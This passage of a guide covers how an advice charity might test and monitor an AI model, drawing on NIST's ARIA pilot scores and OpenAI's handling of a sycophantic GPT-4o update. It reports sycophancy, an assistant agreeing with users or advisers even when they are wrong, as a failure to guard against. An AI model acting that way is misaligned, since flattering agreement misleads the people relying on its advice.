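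OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when live tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early and to announce even subtle changes. It published no figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version or how many experts objected.

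The charity could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. An assistant that always agrees with the adviser's first opinion would be pleasant to use but least helpful on the calls where that opinion is wrong.

### Field tests by public bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency with less reason than a supplier to want a flattering result, runs a programme called ARIA that includes field testing. *Reality Check* (2025) describes this testing as observing people's regular use of AI over several sessions in partly controlled conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on ARIA's pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan travel.

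NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a realistic purpose, such as planning a meal that fitted their own diet, and stopped when they had what they needed. Field testers then rated the application and said how likely they were to cook the meal. Trained annotators separately judged the conversations.

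The table gives the published risk scores for three of the applications, from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. Each application had a different task, so the scores don't show which was best.

| Test and judge | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
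| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The meal planner looked risky in model testing, but its users rated it well. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, or that the scripted prompts didn't resemble real use. Annotators gave the users' own conversations from field testing 3.56, so the difference in prompts seems to explain more of the gap than the difference in raters. Users weren't always more generous than annotators, and they rated the television application worse.

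These numbers are very uncertain because the pilot had only 19 field testers, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using it to rank models. NIST also gave field testers their scenarios and never checked whether anyone cooked the meals, so the pilot was closer to a study session than to live use. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (2026) sets out the parts of such an evaluation for others to follow.

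### Consent, privacy and harm

People in a live test often don't know they are in one, unlike participants in a study. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Mistakes also do more harm when a product has many users. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If a company tested a new version on 1% of them and it seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 50 people.

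Some of the people at risk never use the product. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to write notes. Likewise, the charity's advisers can agree to try an assistant, but a tenant facing eviction hasn't made that choice. The charity should tell callers that advisers may use AI, let them refuse without losing their place in the queue, and ask separately before recording a call for evaluation. Advisers need protection too, because it is hard to refuse an employer. Managers shouldn't use the logs to judge individual staff.

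Before launch, the charity should find out what the supplier stores, for how long, and whether it trains models on the data. Advisers should leave out names and addresses, and never enter a real case on a voting site. Singh and colleagues note that companies can collect the prompts the site sends to their models, so an adviser who pasted in a tenant's letter could pass it to two companies she hadn't chosen.

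A live randomised test is reasonable if both versions have passed the earlier tests, nobody knows which is better, and users can notice and undo a bad result. Some questions fail those conditions:

- **Does the assistant give dangerous advice?** The charity can find out offline, where nobody acts on the answer.
- **Do advisers notice a wrong deadline?** Planting errors in real calls would endanger tenants. Prepared cases with volunteer callers answer the same question.
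- **Is a cheaper assistant good enough, although it did worse in the study?** Tenants would bear the risk while the charity saved the money.
- **Do distressed callers prefer more agreeable advice?** The GPT-4o update shows why their approval wouldn't settle whether the advice was good for them.

### What the charity should monitor

The most important check after launch is for the solicitor to mark about 50 calls by hand each month, chosen at random from those callers have agreed to let the charity record. Calls that advisers flag are useful for finding faults, but they can't show how common faults are. If the solicitor finds no dangerous advice in 50 calls, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. If there is still none after six months, or 300 calls, that upper limit falls to about 1%, provided the assistant hasn't changed.

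| What to monitor | How | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe advice | Solicitor marks 50 random calls a month | Any advice that could cost someone their home |
| Harm and near misses | Advisers and tenants can report a problem in one step | Review the same day |
| Changes in the model | Send the same ten questions every morning | Answers change noticeably |
| Differences between callers | Compare results by language, age and type of problem | One group does clearly worse over several months |
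| Reliance on the assistant | Log how often advisers use it, and check in the marked calls whether they correct it | Use rises while corrections of wrong answers fall |
| Advisers' opinions | Rate new and saved replies together every three months | New replies score worse than saved ones |

The saved replies in the last row help the charity allow for the rising standards that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found. The researchers could remove nearly all of the drift from a model's results by comparing it with other unchanged models judged in the same month. Similarly, the charity can keep 20 replies from the first month and mix them, unlabelled, with 20 new ones. Suppose advisers rated the first month's replies at 5.6 out of 7 in spring, and in autumn they give the same replies 5.1 and the new ones 5.2. The assistant's score has fallen by 0.4 because the advisers have become stricter, and the assistant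 has, if anything, improved slightly. The charity should replace any saved reply that a change in the law has made wrong.

One named person should have the authority to switch the assistant off without waiting for a meeting. The charity should also ask the supplier to keep the previous version available after each update, and it should give advisers enough practice with the handbook to manage without the assistant for a day.
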